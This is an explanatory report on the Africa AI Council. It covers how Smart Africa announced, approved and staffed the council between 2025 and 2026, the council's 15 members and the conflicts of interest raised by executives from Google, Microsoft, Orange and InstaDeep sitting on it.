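# The Africa AI Council: how Smart Africa formed it, who sits on it and what it can do

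## Smart Africa, the African Union and continental AI policy before the council

The Africa AI Council advises African governments on artificial intelligence. It has 15 members, seven of them government ministers. Smart Africa, an alliance of African states that promotes digital development, set it up and announced the members in November 2025. In January 2026 the members met for the first time, and Zimbabwe publicised the seat held by its information technology minister, Tatenda Mavetera. *Minister Mavetera Joins New Africa AI Council as Continent Pushes Digital Ambitions*, from the local news site 263Chat, treated the seat as a gain for the country's standing. So did Bhebhe's *Zimbabwe secures seat on Africa AI Council*, a report in the state-owned press based on the ministry's own announcement.

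### How Smart Africa began

In October 2013 Rwanda hosted the Transform Africa Summit in Kigali, where seven heads of state adopted the Smart Africa Manifesto. The seven countries, listed in VC4A's *Smart Africa*, were Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso. Their presidents promised to put information and communications technology (ICT) at the centre of national development plans, widen access to broadband and prioritise the private sector. The heads of state of the African Union (AU), the organisation of all African states, endorsed the manifesto in January 2014.

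Despite the involvement of presidents, the alliance had a modest legal status for most of its first decade. When the French development agency (AFD) gave it a grant in April 2021, the agency described the secretariat as a non-governmental organisation registered in Kigali. Under an agreement dated 10 November 2021, Smart Africa would become a multilateral organisation with legal personality once five member states had ratified the agreement (Smart Africa, 2021).

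That took until April 2023, when Rwanda's parliament voted for ratification. Smart Africa's release, published by The Guardian Nigeria as *5 Heads of States including a King, 44 ministers* (2023), counted Rwanda as the fifth state to ratify and described the agreement as in force. A TechAfrica News interview (2023) with Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, still put the number of ratifications at about five that May. Business Times' *Rwanda ratifies Smart Africa Alliance agreement* says 20 countries had already ratified at a Board meeting in November 2021, but it seems to confuse approving the text with ratifying it.

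### Who belongs, who decides and who pays

Any African state may join Smart Africa. The AU Commission, the AU's executive arm, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, are permanent members. Companies, universities and non-profit organisations can also join. A company picks one of five tiers (Platinum, Gold, Silver, small and medium-sized enterprise, or start-up), which determines its annual dues. Every Platinum company gets a seat on the alliance's top body. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, joined at that level, MyJoyOnline reported.

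Smart Africa's top body is its Board, chaired by Rwanda's President Paul Kagame. Heads of state and government, the ITU's secretary-general, the AU commissioner responsible for digital affairs and representatives of the Platinum companies sit on the Board, but only the states vote. It sets strategy, approves the yearly plan and budget, and appoints the director general.

The Steering Committee sits one level below the Board and is made up of the member states' ICT ministers, the same ITU and AU officials, and representatives of Platinum and Gold companies. It prepares the Board's agenda, reviews the plan and budget before the Board does, and can create technical and special committees. Here a Platinum company does have a vote, equal to a state's. This matters for the AI council because the Steering Committee endorsed the council in April 2025 and, according to TechAfrica News (2026), leads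 it. The AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, Amani Abou-Zeid, was co-chair of the committee in 2018, when it and the Board met at AU headquarters in Addis Ababa, according to the African Union's *AU Commission Hosts SMART Africa Board & Steering Committee* (2018).

The secretariat in Kigali does the daily work of running projects, raising money and organising events. Lacina Koné has headed it as director general since 2019, according to a statement in allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit* (2026). Koné attends Board and Steering Committee meetings without a vote, but the director general's office drafts the budget and the Board's agenda. Neither Koné nor the staff may take instructions from a government.

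The 2021 agreement also provides for four consultative organs, for ICT ministers, telecoms regulators, national IT agencies and the private sector, but not for an AI council. The provision that comes closest to a legal basis for one is the Steering Committee's power to create committees. The same July 2026 statement about Koné placed the AI council under the continent's ICT ministers. Since those ministers also sit on the Steering Committee, the two descriptions may refer to much the same arrangement.

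Press reports give Smart Africa 39, 40 or 42 member states, and each figure was right at some point. The alliance had 36 members in early 2023 and 37 from that April, when Eswatini joined. The figure of 39 dates from February 2024. It comes from a MyJoyOnline notice about a World Bank grant, and the date comes from TechAfrica News (2024). We Are Tech Africa reported 40 members in June 2024. By December 2024, when the European Commission signed a cooperation arrangement with the alliance, it had 41, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission concludes an “administrative arrangement“ with ‘Smart Africa’*.

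allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), the release that named the council's members, put Smart Africa's membership at 42 in November 2025. TechAfrica News' *Estonia and Smart Africa Forge Partnership to Strengthen Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026) gave the same number in May 2026. Other reports used older figures. Techpoint Africa's *Smart Africa launches Africa AI Council to drive the continent’s AI ambitions* gave 39 when the council was new, and the July 2026 notice in allAfrica gave 31.

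Africa News Agency's *Smart Africa appoints new leadership and expands to 42 countries* links the alliance's growth to 42 members, "following six new accessions", with a ministers' meeting on 24 March 2025. The year should almost certainly be 2026, because Zhakata's *Mavetera elected to lead Africa’s ICT ministers* puts the same meeting on a Tuesday, and 24 March was a Tuesday in 2026 but a Monday in 2025. The six accessions are presumably counted from early 2023, when the alliance had 36 members, because it already had 42 four months before the meeting.

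States and companies pay annual dues, which the Board sets. A state that falls two years behind loses its vote. Donors pay for particular projects. The French grant of 2021 provided 200,000 euros for work on data protection law. In 2023 the alliance signed an agreement with the African Development Bank for a $1.5 million project on digital trade and payments policy in ten countries.

Both are small next to the World Bank's grant to Smart Africa, which is worth about $20 million (15.3 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account). The two sides signed the *Financing Agreement* for it in December 2023. Smart Africa planned to use the money to train 30,000 policymakers and officials, expanding a scheme it had started with about $30,000. Under the same programme, the bank set aside about $6 million for the AU.

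### How the alliance differs from the African Union

The World Bank signed separate agreements with the AU and Smart Africa because they are separate legal persons, even though the AU Commission is a permanent member of the alliance. The AU is older and has more members. It dates from 2001, when it began to replace the Organisation of African Unity, and all 55 countries on the continent belong to it, as its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD (2024), notes. Smart Africa has 42 member states, which leaves 13 AU members outside it. Those 13 are harder to identify because the alliance's announcements give totals without listing the countries. The 42 have not necessarily all ratified, since the 2021 agreement defines a member state as one that has either joined or ratified.

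The two organisations also differ in what they can require of a government. AU members can negotiate a treaty that becomes binding after enough of them ratify it. For example, Mozambique became the fifteenth state to ratify the African Road Safety Charter in February 2026, which meant the charter would become legally binding 30 days later (Ntutumu, 2026, *African Road Safety Charter to Enter into Force*).

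Smart Africa's agreement has no procedure for making law of that kind. Members promise to carry out the Board's decisions in good faith, but each state keeps its sovereignty in applying them, and the organisation may not interfere in essentially domestic matters. The Board can only sanction a member by issuing a formal warning, restricting its vote or restricting its access to funding. A recommendation that the AI council sends to the Board would therefore still depend on each government's willingness to act on it.

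This difference has hardly mattered in AI policy yet, because the AU has not used its treaty-making powers for AI. In 2024 it adopted a strategy, which its members are free to follow or not. Smart Africa had produced its own policy text three years earlier.

### The AI for Africa Blueprint

South Africa held the AU's rotating chair in 2020, and its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, used the position to call for a common African approach to AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Africa Blueprint* (Sedola, Pescino and Greene, 2021) came out of that call, according to the South African minister Ntshavheni. In *Artificial intelligence regulation while encouraging innovation*, Ntshavheni described it as a guide for AU member states, which South Africa meant to table at the AU. Three consultants from GFA Consulting wrote it, with German government money and a working group of officials, companies and academics.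 A library catalogue lists the same text under two of its editors, as *Artificial Intelligence for Africa* (Mashishi and Marwala, 2021), and dates it to 10 November 2021, the day of the Smart Africa agreement.

Most of the Blueprint is advice to governments on writing a national AI strategy. It has five pillars: human capital, moving research "from lab to market", infrastructure, networking (partnerships between public and private bodies), and regulation. Sedola and colleagues leaned towards regulating through codes of conduct and other soft rules, and kept binding law for problems that neither soft rules nor the market can solve. The Blueprint came out a year before ChatGPT and now reads as dated.

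The chapter on the continent as a whole is short but more ambitious. It proposes joint policymaking, a shared data space, and a pan-African cloud that would pool countries' computing capacity. Elsewhere the Blueprint recommends a common data protection regulation and joint regional investment funds.

A list of measures on data sharing also includes a recommendation for "independent advisory councils at national and continental levels" to advise on principles for ethical AI. It is easy to miss because it shares a bullet point with a sentence about engineering standards. The Africa AI Council only partly resembles that idea, because its remit covers infrastructure and investment as well as ethics, and nearly half of its members are serving ministers.

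### The AU's Continental AI Strategy

The AU developed its text through a more official process. The AU Executive Council, a body of ministers, endorsed an outline and told the AU Commission to speed up work on a full strategy. The Commission then formed a working group of member states and pan-African organisations, and opened the draft to comment in online sessions from 19 to 24 April 2024 (African Union, *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy*, 2024). AUDA-NEPAD had meanwhile drafted its own ten-year roadmap as a contribution to the strategy.

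The Executive Council adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. Smart Africa had a connection to the process through Olivier Gakwaya, who had managed emerging technology projects at its secretariat and helped to edit the Blueprint, and who is acknowledged in the strategy as a contributor.

The strategy has five focus areas:

- putting AI to use for African people, institutions and companies, with attention to agriculture, education, health, public services, climate change, and peace and security;
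- addressing risks, including those to human rights, safety, gender equality and the integrity of information;
- building capabilities, which covers electricity and broadband as well as datasets, skills and compute (the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models);
- regional and international cooperation;
- public and private investment.

The strategy details these in fifteen action areas, which range from national governance systems to technical standards for safe AI and a larger African role in global negotiations. Unlike the Blueprint, the strategy covers generative AI and lists disinformation, surveillance, and privacy and copyright violations among its dangers.

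The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members are to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money and train staff. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in the second phase, in 2028. The passage on resources has no budget figure. The AU and its members are to invest and to look for partners who will help pay.

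Under the strategy, the AU Commission is to write a five-year implementation plan, commission African-led research on AI's risks, hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security, and oversee a mechanism for coordinating Africa's part in global AI debates. The AU's specialised agencies and the regional economic communities, such as the Economic Community of West African States, are to help. But the "ultimate and critical responsibility" lies with member states, which have to turn the strategy into national policy. Only six of them (Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal) had a stand-alone AI strategy at the time.

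The chapter on implementation does not name Smart Africa, though the alliance might count as one of the "regional organisations" it mentions. The chapter schedules the creation of an "AI advisory board" for 2025 or 2026 but does not specify who would appoint it. Smart Africa's Steering Committee endorsed the Africa AI Council four months into that period.

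## How the council was announced, approved and constituted

Smart Africa announced the Africa AI Council in February 2025. The Steering Committee approved it in April, and the Board formally established it in November, when the alliance also named the 15 members. The press reported each step as the creation of a new council. The Herald, Zimbabwe's main state-owned daily, later gave a fourth date, 5 January 2026, which is almost certainly a mistake.

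### The announcement in Rabat

Smart Africa presented the council in Rabat, Morocco, on 4 February 2025. Benamara (2025) called the occasion a High-Level Meeting on Artificial Intelligence for Africa in *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa’s AI Future*. According to Moroccan reports, the presentation took place at the African Cybersecurity Forum, which Morocco's information security agency was running until 5 February. One event was probably part of the other.

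Reports also differed on how far the plan had got. The state news agency, MAP (2025), reported discussions about a council that "will consist of" policymakers, industry leaders and other figures from the AI sector. The Moroccan site 7News credited Rabat with unveiling the council's creation, but also quoted a Smart Africa director, Didier Nkurikiyimfura, as saying the official launch would follow in Kigali "in the coming weeks".

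According to Benamara, Smart Africa would hold consultations at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February and the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March, with extraordinary sessions for ministers. It would then present all 15 members at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April. Two partners, the Kenyan technology company Qhala and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), were to help design the council's strategy and secretariat. C4IR also co-hosted the Kigali summit.

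After Rabat, the council had a name, a planned size and a date for its unveiling, but it had no members, and neither the Steering Committee nor the Board had yet announced a decision to create it. Several outlets nevertheless reported it as already established. Broadcast Media Africa's *Africa AI Council Launched To Drive Continent’s Position In Global AI Economy* (2025) said Smart Africa had "officially" established the council by 6 February. ITWeb's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council* was similar. Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (2025) announced a launch in its headline, but its text explained that the members had yet to be unveiled.

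Smart Africa caused some of this itself, since its announcement described the council as established. A week later, on 12 February, the alliance said that it would officially launch the council in April and appoint the members at the Kigali summit (Kassouwi, 2025, *Smart Africa to Launch African AI Council Next April*). By then the Paris consultation had taken place. Kassouwi added that Smart Africa had not yet disclosed the number of members, although the figure, 15, had been public since the day after Rabat.

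### Approval in Kigali

The Steering Committee was the first of Smart Africa's governing bodies to approve the council, at its twentieth meeting, in Kigali. Njoya (2025), in *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council*, dated the announcement to 3 April and quoted the final communiqué, in which the committee "approved the creation" of a body to lead continental coordination on AI. The ITU and the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy co-chaired the meeting, according to Efficacy News' *Smart Africa Steering Committee Endorses Creation of Africa AI Council in Kigali*. The committee also thanked the Gates Foundation for paying for the consultations that led to the decision.

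The council had no members or operating plan when the committee approved it. The committee told the secretariat to consult member states and bring a full plan for putting the council into operation to the next Transform Africa Summit, the alliance's main conference. At the time, Smart Africa expected to hold the summit in Kigali in July, according to CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council*.

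The Global AI Summit on Africa opened in Kigali on the day of the announcement. C4IR and Rwanda's ICT ministry hosted it with the World Economic Forum, on the theme of AI and the continent's young workforce. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, described a two-day meeting of more than 1,000 officials, executives, entrepreneurs and academics. Ochieng (2025), in *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*, wrote of "thousands of delegates" and quoted Kagame's opening argument that Africa should be an active player in AI as well as a market for it. The programme included a colloquium for researchers and a roundtable where African AI start-ups could meet international venture capitalists.

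Smart Africa had promised to name the council's members at the summit, but it did not. Ministers and officials instead gave the council another endorsement in the summit's closing declaration on 4 April. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (AI Expo Africa, 2025) puts the council "under the leadership of the Smart Africa Steering Committee". The signatories were therefore backing a decision the committee had already made, and they added no names or dates.

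Two days later, the Ethiopian News Agency's *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa’s AI Council* (2025) nevertheless reported a launch. It presented the council as the summit's main outcome, a multilateral body that would steer the continent's AI agenda, but named no members because the council had none. That June, Smart Africa's director general, Lacina Koné, told the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations conference, that the alliance had "put together" the council "last April", according to the transcript in IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). This was true of the Steering Committee's decision, but a listener could easily have thought the council was already at work.

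Smart Africa was still inviting nominations for the council's expert working groups, and the notice in iAfrica presented the selection of the council's own members as part of the same process. The deadline was 12 September 2025, more than five months after the summit at which the members were supposed to appear. The notice also described the council as an "advisory body", a more modest role than leading continental coordination, which is how the communiqué had described it.

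### The Board's decision and the Conakry summit

Smart Africa held the Transform Africa Summit from 12 to 14 November in Conakry, rather than in Kigali in July. Guinea had wanted to host the summit in its capital since 2020, according to *Transform Africa Summit 2025* (Ben Mohamed, 2025). It was the first edition in West Africa, and its theme was "AI for Africa: Innovate Locally, Impact Globally". Kagame attended the opening with Guinea's president, Mamadi Doumbouya. Koné recalled there that Kagame had used the 2023 summit to urge African governments to adopt AI quickly, and said that the alliance had since moved "from conversation to coordination".

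Reported attendance rose during the week. Ben Mohamed reported more than 2,000 participants, and Benamara (2025), in *Smart Africa and Guinea Launch Landmark Digital Summit Focused on AI Innovation*, reported more than 3,000. The closing release, which the telecoms industry association SAMENA Council published as *Transform Africa Summit 2025 Confirms the Continental Momentum*, reported more than 7,000 participants, including 45 ministers, and 14 memoranda of understanding.

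The council played a surprisingly small part in the event. On the second day, Guinea launched an online procurement system developed with Rwanda. Smart Africa introduced SANIA, a platform that connects start-ups with investors, and signed an agreement with the payments company Visa. allAfrica's *Guinea at the heart of Africa's digital transformation* (2025) gives a long list of that day's news but does not mention the council, and neither does the closing release.

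Smart Africa announced in a separate release, which allAfrica carried on 18 November, that the Board had "formally established" the council. The alliance listed the seven ministers and eight independent members but did not give the day or place of the Board's decision. Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025) included the council among the announcements made at the summit.

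That is plausible because several members of the Board were in Conakry on the opening day, including Kagame, Doumbouya and the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, whose speech is recorded in ITU's *Transform Africa Summit 2025* (2025). The publication date is also consistent with it. allAfrica also carried the release about the summit's second day on 18 November, five days after the events it described as happening "today", so the release about the council could have been just as late. The Board probably acted between 12 and 14 November. The summit's own releases do not mention the decision, which leaves some doubt about those dates but not about the month.

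This decision gave the council the backing of the alliance's top body and its first members. Smart Africa had promised the names for the Kigali summit on 3–4 April but published them on 18 November, about seven and a half months after the summit closed and nine and a half months after the announcement in Rabat.

The summit's move from July to November may explain part of the delay, since the Steering Committee had asked for the operating plan in time for the summit. But Smart Africa could hardly have named the members by July either, unless it had called for nominations much earlier. It published a list less than ten weeks after the call closed in September, so most of the delay occurred between the Kigali summit and the deadline for nominations.

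### The January 2026 date

Zimbabwean coverage gave a different founding date. Zhakata's *Mavetera joins Africa AI powerhouse*, in The Herald, reported that the council was formally constituted in Conakry on 5 January 2026. Zhakata's *Minister joins Africa Artificial Intelligence powerhouse* and Youth Village's *Zimbabwe Strengthens Continental Digital Influence with Minister Mavetera's Appointment* gave the same date. The three articles are hardly independent, since two have the same author and the third follows them closely, down to the same quotation from Koné.

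That quotation comes from Smart Africa's November release, as does the phrase "landmark step", which Zhakata attributed to the alliance. Conakry also fits November, when the summit met there. Zhakata was evidently describing the Board's November decision but gave the wrong date.

Other Zimbabwean coverage supports this reading. Skyz Metro Radio's *Zimbabwe Secures Seat on Africa Artificial Intelligence Council* (2026) reported the appointment on 8 January and credited the Board with setting up the council, but gave no founding date. 263Chat's *Mavetera Joins Africa Artificial Intelligence Council* (2026) did the same. The ministry's own statement, which Bhebhe quoted at length, does not mention 5 January either. The date might mark a step in the minister's own appointment, such as the arrival of a letter, but that is a guess.

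The Herald, which had published the January date, later printed the correct month. Its article *Smart Africa’s board unveils inaugural AI council* is close to a reprint of the alliance's release, but adds "in November last year" to the sentence about the council's establishment. This carries more weight than a different outlet's disagreement would, because the Herald was contradicting its own earlier report.

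The council dates from November 2025, when Smart Africa named its members. It held its first meeting on 24 January 2026, according to Algérie Presse Service's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026). Algeria's telecommunications minister, Sid Ali Zerrouki, joined by video link, and his ministry called it the "first installation meeting" in a statement that Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Appointed Member of the African Artificial Intelligence Council* (2026) reproduced. The members first met in person in Barcelona that March, according to Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (2026), so they had not gathered in Conakry on 5 January.

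The idea that Kagame chairs the council comes from the same articles. In its November release, Smart Africa wrote that Kagame chairs the Board, whose members include 42 heads of state. Zhakata kept the sentence but replaced "the Board" with "the initiative", which left it unclear what Kagame was chairing. Youth Village named the council instead, and so described a body of 15 people as including 42 African leaders.

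Zimbabwe's ministry had added to the confusion with a statement that correctly described Kagame as the Board's chair but then continued as if the heads of state and senior officials belonged to the council. Kagame is not one of the council's 15 members. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's ICT minister, holds the country's seat. Smart Africa did not identify anyone as the council's chair in its November list.

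## The fifteen members and how they were chosen

Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the ITU jointly chose the council's 15 members. Seven are ministers, and four of the other eight are company executives. One of these executives works for Google and another for Microsoft, which both sell some of the technology the council advises governments on.

### The selection

The call for nominations, as iAfrica published it, was open to researchers, academics, policy experts, entrepreneurs, company leaders and people from civil society. Candidates had to have led work in AI, digital innovation, policy or the building of a local technology sector, and to have contributed to Africa's progress in AI. Almost any senior person in the field could claim both, so the criteria probably ruled out few people. Smart Africa promised to contact shortlisted candidates and then publish the final names. The call did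 not list serving ministers as eligible, so governments may have put them forward separately.

According to the release in allAfrica, the three bodies aimed for a balance of regions and for expertise in all six of the council's fields. The AU Commission and the ITU gave the choice wider backing, but neither was independent of Smart Africa, since both are permanent members and have officials on the Board that established the council. Smart Africa did not name the people on the selection committee or explain how they ranked the candidates.

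Accounts also differ on how many candidates there were. Smart Africa reported more than 400 applications from 57 nationalities. Algeria's telecommunications ministry, in the statement that Algerian Radio reproduced, said its minister was chosen from among 226 "eminent figures, including 54 ministers".

Both figures can be right. The call also covered the working groups, so the 400 may include people who applied only to those, and the 226 may be the candidates for the council itself. Or the committee may have cut 400 applications to 226 before reviewing them closely. The first explanation fits the call's wording a little better, but neither Smart Africa nor the ministry explained its figure.

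The smaller numbers are odd too. Smart Africa has 42 member states, so if there were 54 ministers, either some governments put forward more than one or some candidates came from outside the alliance. The AU has 55 member countries, so at least two of the 57 nationalities were not African, although Smart Africa described the call as "continent-wide".

If the Algerian figures are correct, ministers were just under a quarter of the candidates but got nearly half the seats. About one in eight ministers got a seat, compared with one in 21 or 22 of the other candidates.

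The word "elected" in Tech and Biz's *Microsoft's Akua Gyekye Elected to Inaugural Africa AI Council* is misleading. The article describes an evaluation by the same three bodies, and there is no sign that applicants or member states voted.

### The members

Smart Africa's list of November 2025 gave these names and posts. The regions are the AU's.

| Member | Post in November 2025 | Kind of seat |
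|---|---|---|
| Sid Ali Zerrouki | Minister of post and telecommunications, Algeria | Minister (North Africa) |
| Boukar Michel | Minister of telecommunications and digital economy, Chad | Minister (Central Africa) |
| William Kabogo | Cabinet secretary for information, communications and digital economy, Kenya | Minister (East Africa) |
| Bosun Tijani | Minister of communications, innovation and digital economy, Nigeria | Minister (West Africa) |
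| Paula Ingabire | Minister of ICT and innovation, Rwanda | Minister (East Africa) |
| Cina Lawson | Minister of digital economy and transformation, Togo | Minister (West Africa) |
| Tatenda Mavetera | Minister of ICT, postal and courier services, Zimbabwe | Minister (Southern Africa) |
| Karim Beguir | Founder and chief executive, InstaDeep | Independent (company) |
| Yasser Shaker | Chief executive, Orange Middle East and Africa | Independent (company) |
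| Akua Gyekye | Senior director and head of government affairs for Africa, Microsoft | Independent (company) |
| Alex Okosi | Managing director for Sub-Saharan Africa, Google | Independent (company) |
| Paulin Basinga | Director for Africa, Gates Foundation | Independent (foundation) |
| Chenai Chair | Director, Masakhane African Languages Hub | Independent (research) |
| Vukosi Marivate | Chair of data science, University of Pretoria; co-founder of Lelapa AI and of Deep Learning Indaba | Independent (research) |
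| Walid Naffati | Chief executive and editor-in-chief, Tunisie Haut Débit | Independent (media) |

Smart Africa uses "independent" for any member who is not a minister, including people who represent a company. Executives hold four of the eight independent seats, or 27% of the council. Marivate is harder to classify, because the professorship and Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African machine learning researchers, are academic, but Lelapa AI is a South African start-up that sells language technology. Counting Marivate, five of the eight have a leading role in a technology business or founded one. The five do not include Naffati, who runs a company that publishes technology news.

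All four executives work for companies with owners outside Africa. Google and Microsoft are American, and Orange Middle East and Africa belongs to the French operator Orange. InstaDeep, which builds AI systems for other companies, started in Tunisia, but the German drugmaker BioNTech bought it in 2023. Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, has no seat, although it and the chipmaker Nvidia launched what iAfrica called Africa's first AI factory, a data centre built for AI.

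When Smart Africa first announced the council in February 2025, it promised members from government and business, along with AI experts from civil society and academia, ITWeb reported. The final list only just fits that description. Marivate is an academic, and the Masakhane hub, which works on AI for African languages, can count as civil society, as can the Gates Foundation if the term is read broadly. But no member came from a human rights group, a trade union or a consumer organisation, the groups most likely to object to how a government or company uses AI. *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a separate continental council on AI and public participation, which may give some of these groups another way to take part.

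### Countries and regions

Seven of Smart Africa's 42 member states have a minister on the council. The other 35 have to rely on their ministers' seats on the Steering Committee.

The seven ministers cover all five of the AU's regions. East and West Africa have two each, and North, Central and Southern Africa have one each, which is about as even as seven seats allow. The spread by language is less even, since no Portuguese-speaking country has a seat.

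Smart Africa did not give reasons for individual choices, and neither the size of a country's technology economy nor its experience with AI policy explains which countries got seats. iAfrica counts Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa as the continent's four biggest technology economies, but only Nigeria and Kenya have ministers on the council. South Africa's absence is surprising because its president's call for a common approach led to the 2021 Blueprint. Of the six countries that already had a stand-alone AI strategy in 2024, only Algeria and Rwanda got seats. Some of the missing governments may not have put anyone forward.

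The independent members are harder to sort by region because Smart Africa did not give their nationalities and most have jobs that cover many countries. Marivate's university is in South Africa and Naffati's site is Tunisian, so both countries have a presence on the council even though neither has a minister on it. None of the eight works for an organisation based in Central Africa, where Chad's minister is the only member.

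### Chair, terms and changes of post

Smart Africa does not appear to have named a chair since publishing the list. According to Wolfenden, Didier Nkurikiyimfura, Smart Africa's director of emerging technologies and AI, presented the outcomes of the council's March 2026 meeting in Barcelona, which a chair would normally do. The Steering Committee formally leads the council, so the secretariat may be running the meetings on the committee's behalf.

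It is also unclear whether members hold their seats personally or through their posts. The competitive selection and Koné's praise for "15 exceptional leaders" suggest that they hold them personally. But seven of the seats are for ministers, and Zimbabwe's press treated Mavetera's seat as belonging to the country.

This matters when a member changes jobs. If seats are personal, a minister who loses office could stay on, leaving the council with six ministers and nine other members. If seats go with the post, Google would in effect choose its own representative whenever it appointed a new managing director for the region, and nobody would have to compare that person with other candidates for the seat.

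Smart Africa did not publish the length of members' terms either. Tech and Biz reported that Gyekye was proud to join the "first cohort", which suggests there will be others. Other AI advisory bodies have set their members' terms before appointing anyone. The United Nations' *Open Call for candidates* (2025) set three-year terms for members of its new scientific panel on AI, who serve in a personal capacity. The European Commission offered members of its scientific panel renewable 24-month terms, according to SCAI's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*.

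At least one of the seven ministers, Nigeria's Tijani, was still in office late in 2026. He spoke as minister at an event covered in *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (Jeremiah, 2026) on 3 November. Zimbabwe's president reshuffled the economic ministries that October, but the two changes reported in allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) concerned finance and economic development, so Mavetera presumably kept the ICT ministry. The other 13 members may have changed posts since November 2025, as ministers and regional executives often do.

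### Companies that advise on their own market

According to the call for nominations, the topics in the council's six fields include data centres, cloud computing, partnerships between governments and companies, regulation and technical standards. Google and Microsoft sell cloud and AI services, Orange runs telecoms networks, and InstaDeep sells AI systems. All four could gain or lose from the council's advice, because governments are both their customers and their regulators.

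Some of those governments already think they depend too heavily on American suppliers. Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt have drafted AI policies that treat this dependence as a threat to security and sovereignty, according to a Rest of World report republished by iAfrica. South Africa reached the same conclusion in a draft that it withdrew in April 2026, after the AI tools used in writing it had invented citations. Smart Africa's leadership also warned at a United Nations forum in June 2025 that more than 1,000 African start-ups rely on foreign AI models, according to Digital Watch's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*.

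Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, told Rest of World that Africa cannot do without global suppliers entirely. But it can strengthen its control over sensitive data, improve its public purchasing rules and hold foreign providers more clearly to account. The council could usefully recommend all of these, and each could cost Google or Microsoft money. For example, a rule that health records must stay in local data centres would force a foreign cloud provider to build locally or lose the contract.

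Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. The project stalled because the government would not commit to buying as much computing capacity as the companies wanted. Kenya's minister and Gyekye, Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa, now both sit on the council. There is no evidence that the council has discussed the project, but data centres are within its remit.

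Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the United Nations, has argued against letting companies steer African policy. Okolo's Pan African Review article, *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment*, does not mention the council. Its main example is Brazil, where the government removed content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category of its AI bill in 2025 after lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google. Okolo thinks African governments are more exposed to such lobbying than Brazil because they have less capacity to regulate. Google, Meta and Microsoft had already supported the drafting of Nigeria's AI strategy.

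In an interview with the AI Now Institute, an American research group, Okolo also described how a company can offer a government low prices for the first couple of years, and how the government can then find the system unaffordable once its use has grown. An adviser employed by the seller would have little reason to warn the government about this.

The conflict extends beyond the four executives. The Gates Foundation, which has a seat, helped pay for the council's planning and is working with OpenAI on a $50 million project to bring AI into health care in Rwanda. Some members' organisations also work together. In October 2025, four weeks before Smart Africa published the list, GSMA (2025), the mobile operators' association, announced a project to build language models for Africa. The partners included Orange, the Masakhane hub, Lelapa AI and Qhala, the company that was helping to design the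 council. Orange, Microsoft and Google were also among the companies in the agreements that Biometric Update reported from the Conakry summit. None of this is improper, and some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field, but it means that members without a corporate job may still depend on companies with an executive on the council.

There are good reasons to involve the companies. Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity, and most of its governments cannot afford to close that gap alone. Tijani called private investment essential to turning government reforms into jobs and businesses. Okolo accepts part of this argument, writing in *A Lesson for the Global Majority on External AI Influence*, a newsletter article about the same essay, that corporate and philanthropic partnerships are often the only reliable way to fund AI research in Africa. The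 Kenyan dispute also supports involving suppliers early, since a plan for data centres will fail if nobody has settled who will buy the capacity.

Smart Africa can point to a precedent at the United Nations too. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company, as one of the body's two co-chairs. And executives are a minority on the Africa AI Council, which can only make recommendations.

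These arguments support consulting the companies more than they support giving their employees seats on the council. Governments can ask Microsoft what it would take to build a data centre without asking it to help write the advice they receive on buying cloud services. The European Commission requires the members of its scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider. The same rule would have excluded at least three of the council's eight independent members (those from Google, Microsoft and InstaDeep), and probably Marivate as well.

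A less drastic solution would be to keep the executives but have members declare their financial interests and sit out discussions that affect their employer. The council could also publish its advice. Okolo wants governments to make technology companies disclose any funding relationships with advisory bodies, which would achieve part of this. Smart Africa announced no such safeguards when it named the members. It defended its choices only in general terms, with Koné praising the members' expertise, vision and commitment.

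After the Kigali summit, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that brings together technology companies, researchers and campaigners, wrote in *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* that it favours talks between governments and companies as long as civil society takes part. The council meets that condition only weakly. Smart Africa has since given companies another way to take part. On 1 December 2026, it and the Digital Impact Alliance, a non-profit, launched the AI Leaders Collective to bring officials, researchers and business leaders into the council's six working groups. The partners did not explain how they would select the participants, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

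## The council's powers, staff, money and work so far

The council's mandate is to provide "strategic, actionable recommendations" that help make AI accessible to everyone in Africa, responsibly deployed and beneficial to Africans, according to a release that allAfrica carried in November 2025. By early December 2026, the council did not appear to have published any recommendations.

### What the mandate allows

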